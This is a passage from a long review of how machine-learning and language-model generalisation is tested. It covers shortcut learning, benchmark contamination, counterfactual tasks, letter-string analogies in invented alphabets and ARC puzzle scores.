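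RAVEN also complicates the case for transfer tests. If researchers replaced its shapes with symbols that no network had trained on, but made the wrong answers the same way, a network that had learned to compare the choices with one another might well pass. Its success would look like transfer to a new domain. Changing the domain exposes a shortcut only if it also removes what the shortcut relies on. Multiple-choice tests are especially prone to this flaw, and asking the system to produce the answer itself avoids at least this problem.

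### A dispute about systematic generalisation

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried to train generalisation directly, in response to a 1988 argument by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. Anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and argued that neural networks give no reason to expect it.

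In the experiment, nonsense words stood for coloured circles or for operations on them, such as "repeat three times". People saw 14 example phrases with their meanings and then had to work out 10 new ones. Some of these applied an operation to a colour word that the examples had shown only on its own. The network trained on a long series of such tasks, each with a newly generated language, so memorising a word's meaning in one language didn't help in the next. After training, the researchers froze the network, so it had to work out each new language from the examples in its input. The best run got every answer right when it gave its top choice, while the 25 people got 80.7% right.

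In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) tested a version of the network trained only on answers that followed the rules exactly. They kept the same example phrases and used Lake and Baroni's code to generate 100 new phrases for it to interpret. They tried each phrase with every assignment of words to colours. The network interpreted 51 phrases correctly under every assignment, 24 under some and 25 under none.

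The network failed on some phrases that were very similar to ones it could handle. In the language they used, "x surround y" means x y x, "thrice" repeats a colour three times, and "after" puts what follows it first. Write N for the colour that had appeared only on its own and F for a more familiar one. The network could handle "N surround N after N thrice", but it was right only 46% of the time on "F surround N after N thrice", which means N N N F N F. Lake suggested that the order of the examples might be to blame, and shuffling them raised accuracy to 64%. The order was therefore part of the problem, though Goodale and Mascarenhas reasonably reply that a systematic learner shouldn't depend on it. Accuracy also depended on which colour was N. In the original order, it was 62% for green and 16% for yellow.

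The network also learned repetition only narrowly. Every operation in training had produced between two and eight circles, and the network couldn't learn a word for "repeat nine times" or even "repeat once". When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without operations of length four, it couldn't reliably repeat something four times, although it had trained on shorter and longer ones.

Lake and Baroni had reported that their best run could infer some rules absent from its training, so the network could go beyond its training in some ways. They could also point out that people make mistakes on these tasks. Goodale and Mascarenhas didn't give their new phrases to people, so the comparison with humans remains unsettled, but a network that fails a quarter of the phrases every time doesn't look much like a person who makes occasional mistakes. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) had already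 criticised the network for unreliable results on several examples.

The failures have two causes. The 100 phrases came from the same kind of language as the original ten, so a longer ordinary test would have exposed the problem. "Repeat nine times" lay outside the range of the training data, so no number of held-out tasks from that range would have shown that the network couldn't do it.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also argue that even good behaviour wouldn't have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn. In a language with just four sentences, which say that *a* sees *a*, *a* sees *b*, *b* sees *a* and *b* sees *b*, a system that stores all four as a list will pass every possible test. But the list doesn't explain why a system that has one of the sentences should have the others, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted explained. Goodale and Mascarenhas's argument seems right, but it matters less for larger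 languages, where a list soon becomes impractical and success on enough new sentences is good evidence that the system uses their parts.

### Contamination

The developers of these networks generated the training data themselves, so they could check exactly what was new in a test. That is much harder with a language model trained on a large part of the web. Its training data may include the test items or close copies of them, which is known as contamination.

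A search of the training data for text that matches the test will miss paraphrases and translations. People without access to the data can instead check what the model can recite.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check of this sort. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems based on real bug reports from 12 open-source projects. A model succeeds if it writes a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out whatever they had memorised. For some problems, each of the three models could reproduce the original programmer's fix or specific details of the problem statement word for word.

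The contamination is more serious because some of the benchmark's problems are faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve consistently, and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Many of the hidden tests rejected correct fixes, for instance because they required a function name that the problem statement never mentioned. A model that solved all the other problems and none of these would score about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

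A model can pass such a test by remembering the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement didn't mention. The model recalled in its written reasoning that the parameter was added to the software around version 4.1. Contamination supplied the missing information, so a correct answer was very little evidence of programming skill.

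If a model can recite a test item, that is good evidence that it trained on the item, but a failure to recite proves little. The prompt may have been wrong, or the model may have kept something useful from the item without being able to repeat it. Even when a model does recite an item, we can't tell from that how much the memory raised its score.

### Private, generated and rewritten items

Testers can try to avoid contamination rather than detect it. OpenAI recommends tests that experts write privately. It says that anyone who publishes a test should protect it with a password or include a canary string, a distinctive marker that lets developers filter the files out of their training data. The filter works only if developers use it and everyone who copies the test copies the marker too.

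Outsiders can't examine private tests for faults. Other researchers found RAVEN's flaw because they had the data. Public tests can have faults too. OpenAI recommended switching to another test, SWE-Bench Pro, but later audited it and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

A program can generate new items for each test, so that no copy exists beforehand for a system to memorise. But the items all share patterns introduced by the program. RAVEN's puzzles were new in this sense, and a network could still solve them from the answer choices alone.

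A compromise is to rewrite existing items. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 test questions from GSM8K, a popular public set of school mathematics problems, and turned them into templates. They replaced names and numbers with variables and added conditions, such as that the answer must be a whole number. They then generated 50 versions of each template, making 50 tests of 100 questions each, and tested 25 language models on them.

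A model's scores often varied widely between tests that differed only in names and numbers. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart. Mirzadeh and colleagues take this as a sign of fragile reasoning, but chance could account for much of it. If a model with a sound method gets each question right with probability 0.8, the standard deviation of its score on 100 questions is √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points. The best and worst of 50 such scores would typically be about 18 points apart.

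The direction of the differences is better evidence. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was high compared with the scores on the new versions. Changing only the names made little difference to the average, while changing the numbers lowered it. Contamination would explain this, since a memorised answer doesn't help once the numbers change. The original numbers might also have been easier, which would have helped all 25 models, although the researchers chose new numbers from similar ranges and checked that the models could do the arithmetic.

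"GSM-Symbolic" tested models on maths problems with added clauses that had no bearing on the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but two of the models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The added clauses lowered every model's accuracy, by over 65% for Phi-3-mini and significantly for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Giving a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause mostly didn't help.

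This looks more like a shortcut than contamination. In most school problems every number matters, so "use all the numbers" gives the same answer as the intended method across almost all of the training distribution, and an ordinary held-out test would rarely distinguish the two. A person might make the same mistake after years of such problems. All the models in the experiment date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not describe current ones.

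Templates are also limited because every version of a problem has the same solution steps. A model that has learned the steps for each of the 100 templates will handle any names and numbers. GPT-4o did almost as well on the new versions as on the originals. It may have had a general method, or its training may have covered these types of problem so well that it didn't need one. Changing a basic assumption of the task, such as the order of the alphabet, would be a more demanding test.

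### When only the kind is familiar

Removing every copy of a test item from the training data may therefore not be enough, since a new problem about Oliver's kiwis is still a familiar kind of problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues mention GSM1K, a private set of new questions written in the style of GSM8K. Because the style is the same, GSM1K can show whether a model has memorised GSM8K's questions, but not whether it could solve problems in a different style.

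In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and Grietzer (2026) looked for training items that have the same content as a test item but different wording, which standard methods of removing contamination miss. They searched the training data of Olmo, a language model whose developers publish its data, and found such items for 76% of a set of Codeforces competition problems and for all of MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises.

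Fine-tuning models on reworded items from a benchmark raised their accuracy on *other* items from the same benchmark by up to 22 percentage points. The gain was 10 or 11 points when the share of reworded items was realistic, although the effect varied between benchmarks. At realistic shares, reworded items helped about as much as exact copies, or more. Fine-tuning on items that were only similar in topic produced no such gain.

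It isn't clear what the models learned. They may have learned the benchmark's conventions, or a set of methods that recur in its problems. Most of the improvement didn't carry over to related benchmarks that tested similar concepts, which Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalisation. A tester who searched the fine-tuning data for the held-out items would have found no copies or paraphrases, and would have needed a different benchmark to discover how little the models had gained.

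## What happens when a familiar analogy is moved to an invented alphabet?

People solve simple letter-string puzzles about as well in an invented alphabet as in the ordinary one. Language models released between 2022 and 2024 did much worse in the invented alphabet, at least when they had to answer immediately. Researchers mostly agree on these results but disagree about whether the models lacked the abstraction or repeatedly made errors tracking letter positions in an unfamiliar list.

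### Counterfactual tasks and comprehension checks

A counterfactual task is a familiar task with one default assumption changed. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), who introduced the term in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, treat a task as a function that turns an input x into an output under a set of conditions w, which they call a world. An ordinary held-out test changes x and keeps w the same, while a counterfactual test changes w. For adding two-digit numbers, the default world is base 10. One counterfactual world is base 9, which has no digit 9 and carries at nine instead of ten:

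27 + 62 = 89 in base 10

27 + 62 = 100 in base 9

To add 27 and 62 in base 9, we first add the units (7 + 2), which make nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. The next column (2 + 6 + 1) also makes nine, so the answer is 100. The procedure is the same as in base 10, so a model that has learned to add should do about as well in either base, and a model that has mostly memorised base-10 sums should do worse in base 9.

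A model might also fail because it missed the instruction about base 9. Wu and colleagues therefore gave each task a comprehension check, a much easier question whose answer also depends on the changed assumption. For base 9, they asked which whole number comes next. If a model answers that 20 comes after 18, it has understood the instruction, but if it answers 19, it is still working in base 10.

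"Reasoning or Reciting?" tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 tasks with changed rules, with and without a request to think step by step. One task used a version of the programming language Python that numbers the items in a list from one instead of zero, and another used chess with the knights and bishops swapped. The models usually beat chance under the changed rules but did consistently worse than under the usual ones, even though GPT-4 usually passed checks that it understood the changes. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples of addition narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

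Familiarity seems to explain much of the pattern. The models added better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer. But the models that did better under the default conditions usually did better under the changed ones too, which suggests that some of their skill carried over. Wu and colleagues conclude that the same model can both reason and recite.

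It is hard to be sure that the two versions of a task are equally difficult. Base 11 has an extra digit, and musicians who want a note from a melody in an unusual key often recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step. If a change makes the task harder for everyone, a drop in a model's score is weak evidence of memorisation. Researchers have checked for this with letter strings by giving both versions to people.

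### GPT-3 against students

The dispute over letter strings began with Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), who compared GPT-3 with 57 undergraduates in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their puzzles used six kinds of change:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | a b c d → a b c d e |
| Successor | a b c d → a b c e |
| Predecessor | b c d e → a c d e |
| Remove a repeated letter | a b b c d e → a b c d e |
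| Fix the sequence | a b c w e → a b c d e |
| Sort | a d c b e → a b c d e |

In the simplest puzzles, the solver applies the change to another run of letters, such as *i j k l*. Harder puzzles also require up to three "generalisations", for instance from single letters to pairs, from letters to numbers, or from a forward run to a backward one.

GPT-3's odds of answering correctly were 1.76 times the students' odds. If the students had got half the puzzles right, GPT-3 would have got about 64% right. Both did worse as the number of generalisations rose, and they tended to find the same kinds of puzzle hard (the correlation was 0.7). GPT-3 also beat 40 students on digit matrices, a text version of Raven's matrices that Webb and colleagues invented for the study. It did well on some puzzles that went from letters to words, where the solver has to change *cold cool warm* in the way *a b c*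 changes to *a b d*. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy without any training for these tasks.

De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) replicated GPT-3's matrix result with Mixtral-8x7B, a model whose weights anyone can download, in a paper also titled *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The letter-string results are harder to interpret because puzzles of this kind had been in print for decades.

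### Shuffling the alphabet

In *Response*, which they first posted in 2023, Hodel and West (2024) objected to the conclusion. They thought GPT-3 had probably trained on similar puzzles, so they tested it with a shuffled alphabet beginning *x y l k w b f z t n*. They also made the steps bigger, so that *x y l k* changed to *x y l b*, skipping *w*. GPT-3 attempted 50 puzzles of each kind, and 121 undergraduates attempted one of each. The students did about as well as in the ordinary alphabet. GPT-3 got less than 10% right on four of the six kinds. It held up only on removing a repeated letter and on sorting, where every letter of the answer is already in the string.

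Before the students took the test, Hodel and West showed their puzzles to Webb, who wrongly expected people to find them much harder too. The experiment is weak evidence about why GPT-3 failed, because the students' version of the test changed the alphabet's order and the step size at the same time. The comprehension check was also lenient. To pass, GPT-3 had to keep only 30% of its original accuracy with the new alphabet and ordinary steps, and it still failed on predecessor puzzles.

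Lewis and Mitchell varied the alphabet more gradually in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They made 28 alphabets by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and others from symbols such as punctuation marks. Each of 263 people attempted 14 puzzles, and three GPT models attempted a much larger set. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over ordinary and invented alphabets. The last two columns leave out the symbol alphabets, as does GPT-3's score for one generalisation.

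| | No generalisations | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

On the simplest puzzles, people's accuracy barely depended on the alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell as the alphabet became stranger and was lowest with symbols. This contrast was weaker on harder puzzles, partly because both people and models did badly on them. People's accuracy also dropped substantially when a puzzle combined symbols with one generalisation, so people cope easily with a new alphabet only on easy puzzles.

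### Moving the blank and reordering the stories

Lewis and Mitchell also changed the digit matrices in two ways. A digit matrix is a three-by-three grid of numbers with the bottom-right cell blank. They moved the blank to another cell in one variant and replaced the digits with symbols in the other. The symbols had no order, so they left puzzles with rising or falling numbers out of that variant. In all, 301 people solved ten matrices each.

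| | Original | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

The models did better than people on the original matrices and much worse once the blank moved. GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions when asked, so it hadn't overlooked the change. One possible reason for the drop is that an answer in the bottom-right corner is the next thing in the text, which is what language models are trained to predict. If the blank is in the middle, the model has to work out the answer partly from cells that come after it. That would be a difficulty with the format, but someone who has found the rules of a matrix can usually fill in any cell.

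Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference. The models successfully transferred to new material, a result that summaries of the dispute often omit. The remaining puzzles depended on which items were the same and which were different. The models could evidently apply such relations to symbols, but they couldn't reliably use an order they had just been given.

GPT-4's accuracy also depended on the order of the answers when it had to choose which of two stories was analogous to a third. It got 18 out of 18 right when the correct story came first and 13 out of 18 when it came second. The 245 people in the experiment got 78% right in either order. GPT-4's two scores differ by only five stories, and chance alone would produce such a one-sided result about once in 16 times. But Webb and colleagues' data showed the same bias, with 16 right in one order and 11 in the other.

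### The counting explanation

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that a solver has to convert the letters of a shuffled alphabet into positions in the list, which requires counting, and that language models were known to count badly. In their view, the new alphabet tested counting as well as analogy, so the low scores were weak evidence about the models' ability to reason by analogy.

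To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. The puzzles used Hodel and West's alphabet, with steps of one or two places. In one puzzle, *q a h v* changed to *q a h m*, and the model had to change *k w b f* in the same way. It wrote code to look up the positions of the letters, starting from zero:

q a h v → 12, 13, 14, 15

q a h m → 12, 13, 14, 17

The model inferred that the last letter's position goes up by two. It then used code again to find the letter two places after *f*, and gave the correct answer, *k w b t*. The prompt hadn't mentioned code or positions.

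In the published version of their reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) report that GPT-4 got 21.7% of the puzzles right without code and did about as well as people with it. The human results came from 99 people who solved puzzles with steps of one and 97 who solved puzzles with steps of two. The error counts in the 2024 version imply that GPT-4 with code got 40 of 60 puzzles right with steps of one and 30 of 60 with steps of two.

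The two versions of GPT-4 also differed in their prompts and settings, so Webb and colleagues reran the code version with instructions not to use code. It scored 22.5%, almost the same as the version without code. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step in words helped somewhat, but it still scored well below people. They also asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet. For distances of up to two places in either direction, it was right only 10.8% of the time.

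Hodel and West's puzzles were already online when this version of GPT-4's training data ended, so the model may have seen them in training. Webb and colleagues therefore made up another alphabet, and the model with code did about as well with it. Without code, an earlier version of GPT-4, whose training data ended before the puzzles appeared, did about as well as the later one. Neither result suggests that the models had memorised the answers.

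Lewis and Mitchell disagree that the puzzles require counting. To change *b f z t*, a solver only needs to know that *n* comes after *t*, not that *t* is the ninth letter. They also point out that the code turned an unfamiliar puzzle into a familiar one about numbers, when the invented alphabet was meant to test whether the model understood "next" in an unfamiliar order. Webb and colleagues answer that people also solve hard problems by redescribing them in familiar terms, and that the model produced the redescription on its own.

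Finding a useful redescription is part of making analogies, as Mitchell herself argued against structure-mapping. But the experiment doesn't show why GPT-4 recovered with code. The model may have had a general rule about successors and needed help only with positions, or it may have learned a good rule for numbers from the many number sequences in its training data and needed the code to convert letters to numbers. Either way, GPT-4 with code was more capable than GPT-4 alone, which may be what matters in practice.

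### Were the models able to find the next letter?

Lewis and Mitchell checked whether the models could use the new alphabets at all by giving each model an alphabet and asking which letter came after or before a given one. GPT-4 was always right about the next letter, and right at least 97% of the time about the previous one, even for letters that had moved. GPT-3 found the next letter 82% of the time when letters had moved, and GPT-3.5 found the previous one 75% of the time.

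For GPT-4, at least, failed look-ups can't account for most of the errors. Even if a puzzle needed five look-ups, each with a 97% chance of success, at least one would fail only about 14% of the time (1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.14). GPT-4 got 55% of the simplest puzzles wrong.

This seems to contradict the finding that GPT-4 could hardly ever tell how far apart two letters were. The two groups used different versions of GPT-4 and also asked different questions. A model can name the letter after *t* by finding *t* in the prompt and copying what follows it. To say how *v* relates to *m*, it has to find both letters and compare their positions. A letter-string puzzle needs both skills, because the solver has to recognise the step in the example and then take the same step elsewhere. The comprehension checks tested only whether the model could take the step.

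Whether recognising the step counts as an auxiliary demand depends on its size. Seeing that *m* is two places after *v* arguably takes some counting, but seeing that *g* comes directly after *v* only requires recognising the successor relation, which the puzzle is supposed to test. The counting explanation is therefore fairly good for Hodel and West's puzzles, most of which needed steps of two, and rather weak for Lewis and Mitchell's simplest puzzles. It doesn't apply to the matrices with a moved blank.

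### Children, adults and four models

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues added children to the comparison in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (2026). They tested 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults, and four models: Claude 3.5, Gemma-2 27B, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 405B. Each model took the test about as many times as there were people in a group, with slightly different puzzles each time.

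Everyone solved five puzzles in the Latin alphabet and then five with the same rules in each of two others. Greek was the near-transfer alphabet. The models got the names of the Greek letters (alpha, beta and so on) because they could recite the alphabet in that form. The far-transfer alphabet was a list of symbols:

`* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ { ? = :`

In the easiest symbol puzzle, `* @` changes to `* %`, so `~ $` should change to `~ {`. (The paper's answer key treats `=` as the symbol after `{`, although `?` comes between them in its list. Adults could hardly have done so well on a test with that fault, so it is probably a misprint.)

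| | Latin | Greek | Symbols | Change, Latin to symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.89 | +0.01 |
| Children | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.67 | +0.05 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.46 | −0.22 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.14 | −0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.48 | −0.37 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.27 | −0.52 |

The last column is more informative about transfer than the symbol scores alone, which also depend on how good each solver is at such puzzles in general. GPT-4o was nearly as good as adults in the Latin alphabet, and the comparison between them is:

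- Adults: 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01
- GPT-4o: 0.48 − 0.85 = −0.37
- Difference in change: 0.01 − (−0.37) = 0.38

Moving to symbols lowered GPT-4o's score by 38 percentage points more than it lowered adults' scores. Subtracting the adults' drop removes any difficulty that symbols add equally for everyone. Based on the spread of scores in the paper, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But the standard error reflects variation between people and between versions of the same five puzzles, and five different puzzles might have given a different gap.

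The subtraction also assumes that adults and GPT-4o would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Practice may have helped people more, since they saw the same five rules three times. The models' prompts included their earlier puzzles and answers to give them the same chance to learn, but this seems to have lowered some models' scores. In a smaller follow-up, Llama scored 0.20 on symbols with this history and 0.43 without it.

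Children are a useful comparison because they weren't especially good at the puzzles. GPT-4o scored 23 points higher than they did in the Latin alphabet but 19 points lower with symbols. Anyone using only the Latin-alphabet scores to predict which would do better in an unfamiliar alphabet would have wrongly picked GPT-4o.

### What the neighbour test rules out

Stevenson and colleagues also showed each model an alphabet and asked which letter or symbol came one or two places before or after a given one. Claude 3.5 did about equally well in all three alphabets, but its score on the analogies fell from 0.68 to 0.46. The drop therefore can't come simply from being unable to read the list of symbols or find a neighbour in it.

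The other models' results are less clear. Llama did badly on the neighbour test with symbols, so poor look-ups may explain much of its drop. GPT-4o did well on that test with both Latin and Greek letters, so poor look-ups don't explain why its analogy score fell by 22 points from Latin to Greek.

A further test used analogies with only one rule each. All four models could solve every rule in the Latin alphabet and could repeat an item in any alphabet, but they all had trouble with "one before", "two before" and "two after" when the alphabet was made of symbols. Claude could name the symbol before a given one when asked directly, but had trouble when it had to infer this relation from an example. GPT-4 had a similar problem when it had to say how far apart two letters were. Stevenson and colleagues interpret this pattern as a failure to carry over the idea of an alphabet as an ordered list,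 while Webb and colleagues would presumably call it a difficulty with counting. The two groups seem to agree roughly on which step fails, but disagree about whether that step is part of the analogy.

Some evidence suggests that the models depended on orders they had already learned. In another small follow-up, Stevenson and colleagues arranged the symbols by their numbers in Unicode, the standard code for characters, an order that a model may well have learned in training. Claude's score rose from 0.40 to 0.72, the same as its score in Greek. Gemma's rose from 0.04 to 0.36, but GPT-4o's stayed the same and Llama's barely changed.

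*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) looked inside a smaller Llama model for a single representation of all ordered lists. It reports that accuracy fell as the alphabet moved further from the usual order. If the model had such a representation, its internal activity on the puzzles should have resembled its activity on other "what comes next?" tasks, with the resemblance fading gradually as the alphabet became more shuffled. The researchers did not find this pattern, but they note that differences between the tasks could explain why.

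### Would current models still fail?

All of these models answered under conditions that didn't suit them. Stevenson and colleagues limited each answer to ten tokens (a token is a short word or part of one), which left no room for written reasoning. Lewis and Mitchell also used simple prompts and left reasoning models for later work, because the original claim was about solving new problems without help. But people could think for as long as they liked before typing, while a model that has to answer at once can't work through the problem in writing first. Wu and colleagues make a related point about people, who may have the competence to handle a changed task but need time to perform it well.

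The models tested are also out of date. The newest came out in 2024, and developers have since replaced them with reasoning models, many of which can run code. There seems to be no published test of these newer models on letter strings in invented alphabets, so the gap has not been measured for them. The review *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (May 2026) still relies on Lewis and Mitchell's results for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

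More recent work covers only parts of the question. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested two small open models on puzzles in the ordinary alphabet. After two examples, both could mostly find the next letter, but they had more trouble finding the previous one. On the predecessor puzzles, the Gemma model got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time, though it always copied the last letter correctly. Finding the previous letter can therefore be hard for a small model even in an alphabet it knows.

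*The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) tested newer models on a different counterfactual task, answering questions from a table that contradicted real-world facts. GPT-5.4-Mini's score did not drop on simple look-up questions, but it fell by about 10 points on harder questions and 19 on the hardest. The task differs from letter strings because the changed facts conflict with what the model knows, whereas a list of symbols has no usual order to conflict with. The result does show that changing a default assumption could still lower a 2026 model's score.

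The gap between models and people on simple letter strings has very likely shrunk a great deal. A model that writes out each symbol's position before answering avoids most of the difficulty that Webb and colleagues blamed for the failures, and GPT-4 already matched people once it could run code. A retest would need new alphabets, because the old puzzles are now in public repositories. It should also test models with and without code, and check whether they can name the relation between two symbols as well as find a symbol's neighbour. If a model passed both of those checks but still failed the analogies, trouble with counting would be a much less plausible explanation.

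## What do the ARC puzzle scores show about transfer?

Nobody seems to have given the letter strings to current models, but there is a much longer record of results on Chollet's grid puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up, runs contests on the puzzles and tests new models on them. Over three versions of the test, the best models have gone from solving almost none of the puzzles to solving most or all of them. Some of the improvement comes from systems working out new rules during the test, and some probably comes from training on large numbers of similar puzzles. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

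### A grid puzzle

Here is an invented puzzle in ARC's format. Each digit stands for a colour, and 0 is the background.

```
Example 1              Example 2              Test
2 2 0 0     5 5 0 0    3 0 0 0     0 0 0 0    0 0 0 7
2 0 0 0  →  5 0 0 0    0 0 4 4  →  0 0 3 3    0 6 0 0  →  ?
0 0 0 5     0 0 0 0    0 0 4 4     0 0 3 3    6 6 6 0
```

In each example, the larger shape takes the colour of the single square, and the square disappears. So the answer is:

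```
0 0 0 0
0 7 0 0
7 7 7 0
```

The rules "turn 2 into 5" and "the shape on the left takes the other one's colour" both fit the first example but not the second. The solver has to ignore the particular colours and positions and keep the relation between the larger shape and the smaller one. As with letter strings, the examples are the source and the test grid is the target. The two look alike, so the analogy between them is close, but how far a system has to generalise beyond its training depends mostly on whether it has trained on puzzles with this sort of rule.

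ARC's designers tried to make sure that a system hasn't already learned the puzzles in training. Chollet and colleagues write that people made every puzzle by hand and that each follows a different logic. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and a puzzle typically comes with three examples, which is too few for ordinary statistical learning. The puzzles assume only what young children know about objects and small numbers. ARC Prize takes its official scores from puzzles it has never published. The solver gets at most two attempts and has to produce the whole output grid, so there are no answer choices to exploit as there were in RAVEN.

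A new rule doesn't have to involve new concepts, though. Vakde says in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that every concept needed for the first version's evaluation puzzles also occurs in its training puzzles. This is partly deliberate, because ARC Prize wants the training puzzles to introduce all the basic knowledge a solver needs. The test therefore mainly measures whether a solver can combine known concepts in new ways, and much less whether it can handle new domains.

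### Six years of scores

Most of the scores in the table come from ARC Prize, including the December 2024 result, which is in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's figures for GPT-3 and GPT-4o. *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper that introduced the second version, gives o3's 3%, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the 95.8% in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The July 2026 score is from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A harness is the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the contest results of December 4, 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on the third version.

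| Version | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| | 2020 | Contest winner | About 20% |
| | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| | 2024 | Contest winner | 53.5% |
| | December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computing |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| | 2025 | Contest winner | 24.0% |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| | December 2026 | Contest winner | 91.25% |
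| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, or 99.9% with an adapted harness |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3%, or 100% with an adapted harness |
| | December 2026 | Contest winner | 72.6% |

Scores on the same version of ARC don't all come from the same set of puzzles, so small differences mean little. Between 2020 and early 2024, developers made language models more than 10,000 times larger, while the best score on ARC-AGI-1 stayed around 34%, according to *ARC-AGI-2*. Scores then rose sharply, but fell again with each new version.

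The second version kept the format but made the puzzles harder, with several rules to apply in sequence. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from the second. The drop from 75.7% to 3% is therefore weak evidence about transfer on its own. The two scores also came from different models, since OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it released wasn't the one ARC Prize had tested in December.

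The contest winners work under much tighter limits than the commercial models. ARC Prize cuts off internet access during scoring, so entrants can't use GPT or Claude. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the computing budget as $50 for 120 puzzles. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) gives the limit for ARC-AGI-3 as nine hours on one graphics processor. In 2026, four teams passed the 85% needed for the ARC-AGI-2 grand prize. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, and the company Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest. These are impressive results for small systems, but the entrants built the systems for this test, so the scores partly reflect the entrants' own skill.

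### How the scores rose

The 2020 winner used program search. People wrote a library of small operations on grids, and a computer tried sequences of them until one turned every example input into its output. It then ran that program on the test grid. The invented puzzle might need four operations: find the shapes, pick out the largest, give it the colour of the smallest, and erase the smallest. A library of 100 operations allows 100⁴, or 100 million, four-step sequences, and each further step multiplies the number by 100. The method therefore finds only short programs. As with the 1960s program ANALOGY, people had also done much of the abstracting in advance, so a correct answer is weak evidence of transfer.

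This approach still works to some extent. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a 2026 program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. A more flexible version replaces the library with a language model. In Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, a model proposes rules in plain English, and the system tests them on the examples and keeps revising them. It scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. Nobody had to write down "the largest shape" beforehand. Applying that idea to a grid would be fairly far transfer if the model learned it from ordinary text, but much less impressive if it learned it from thousands of ARC-like puzzles.

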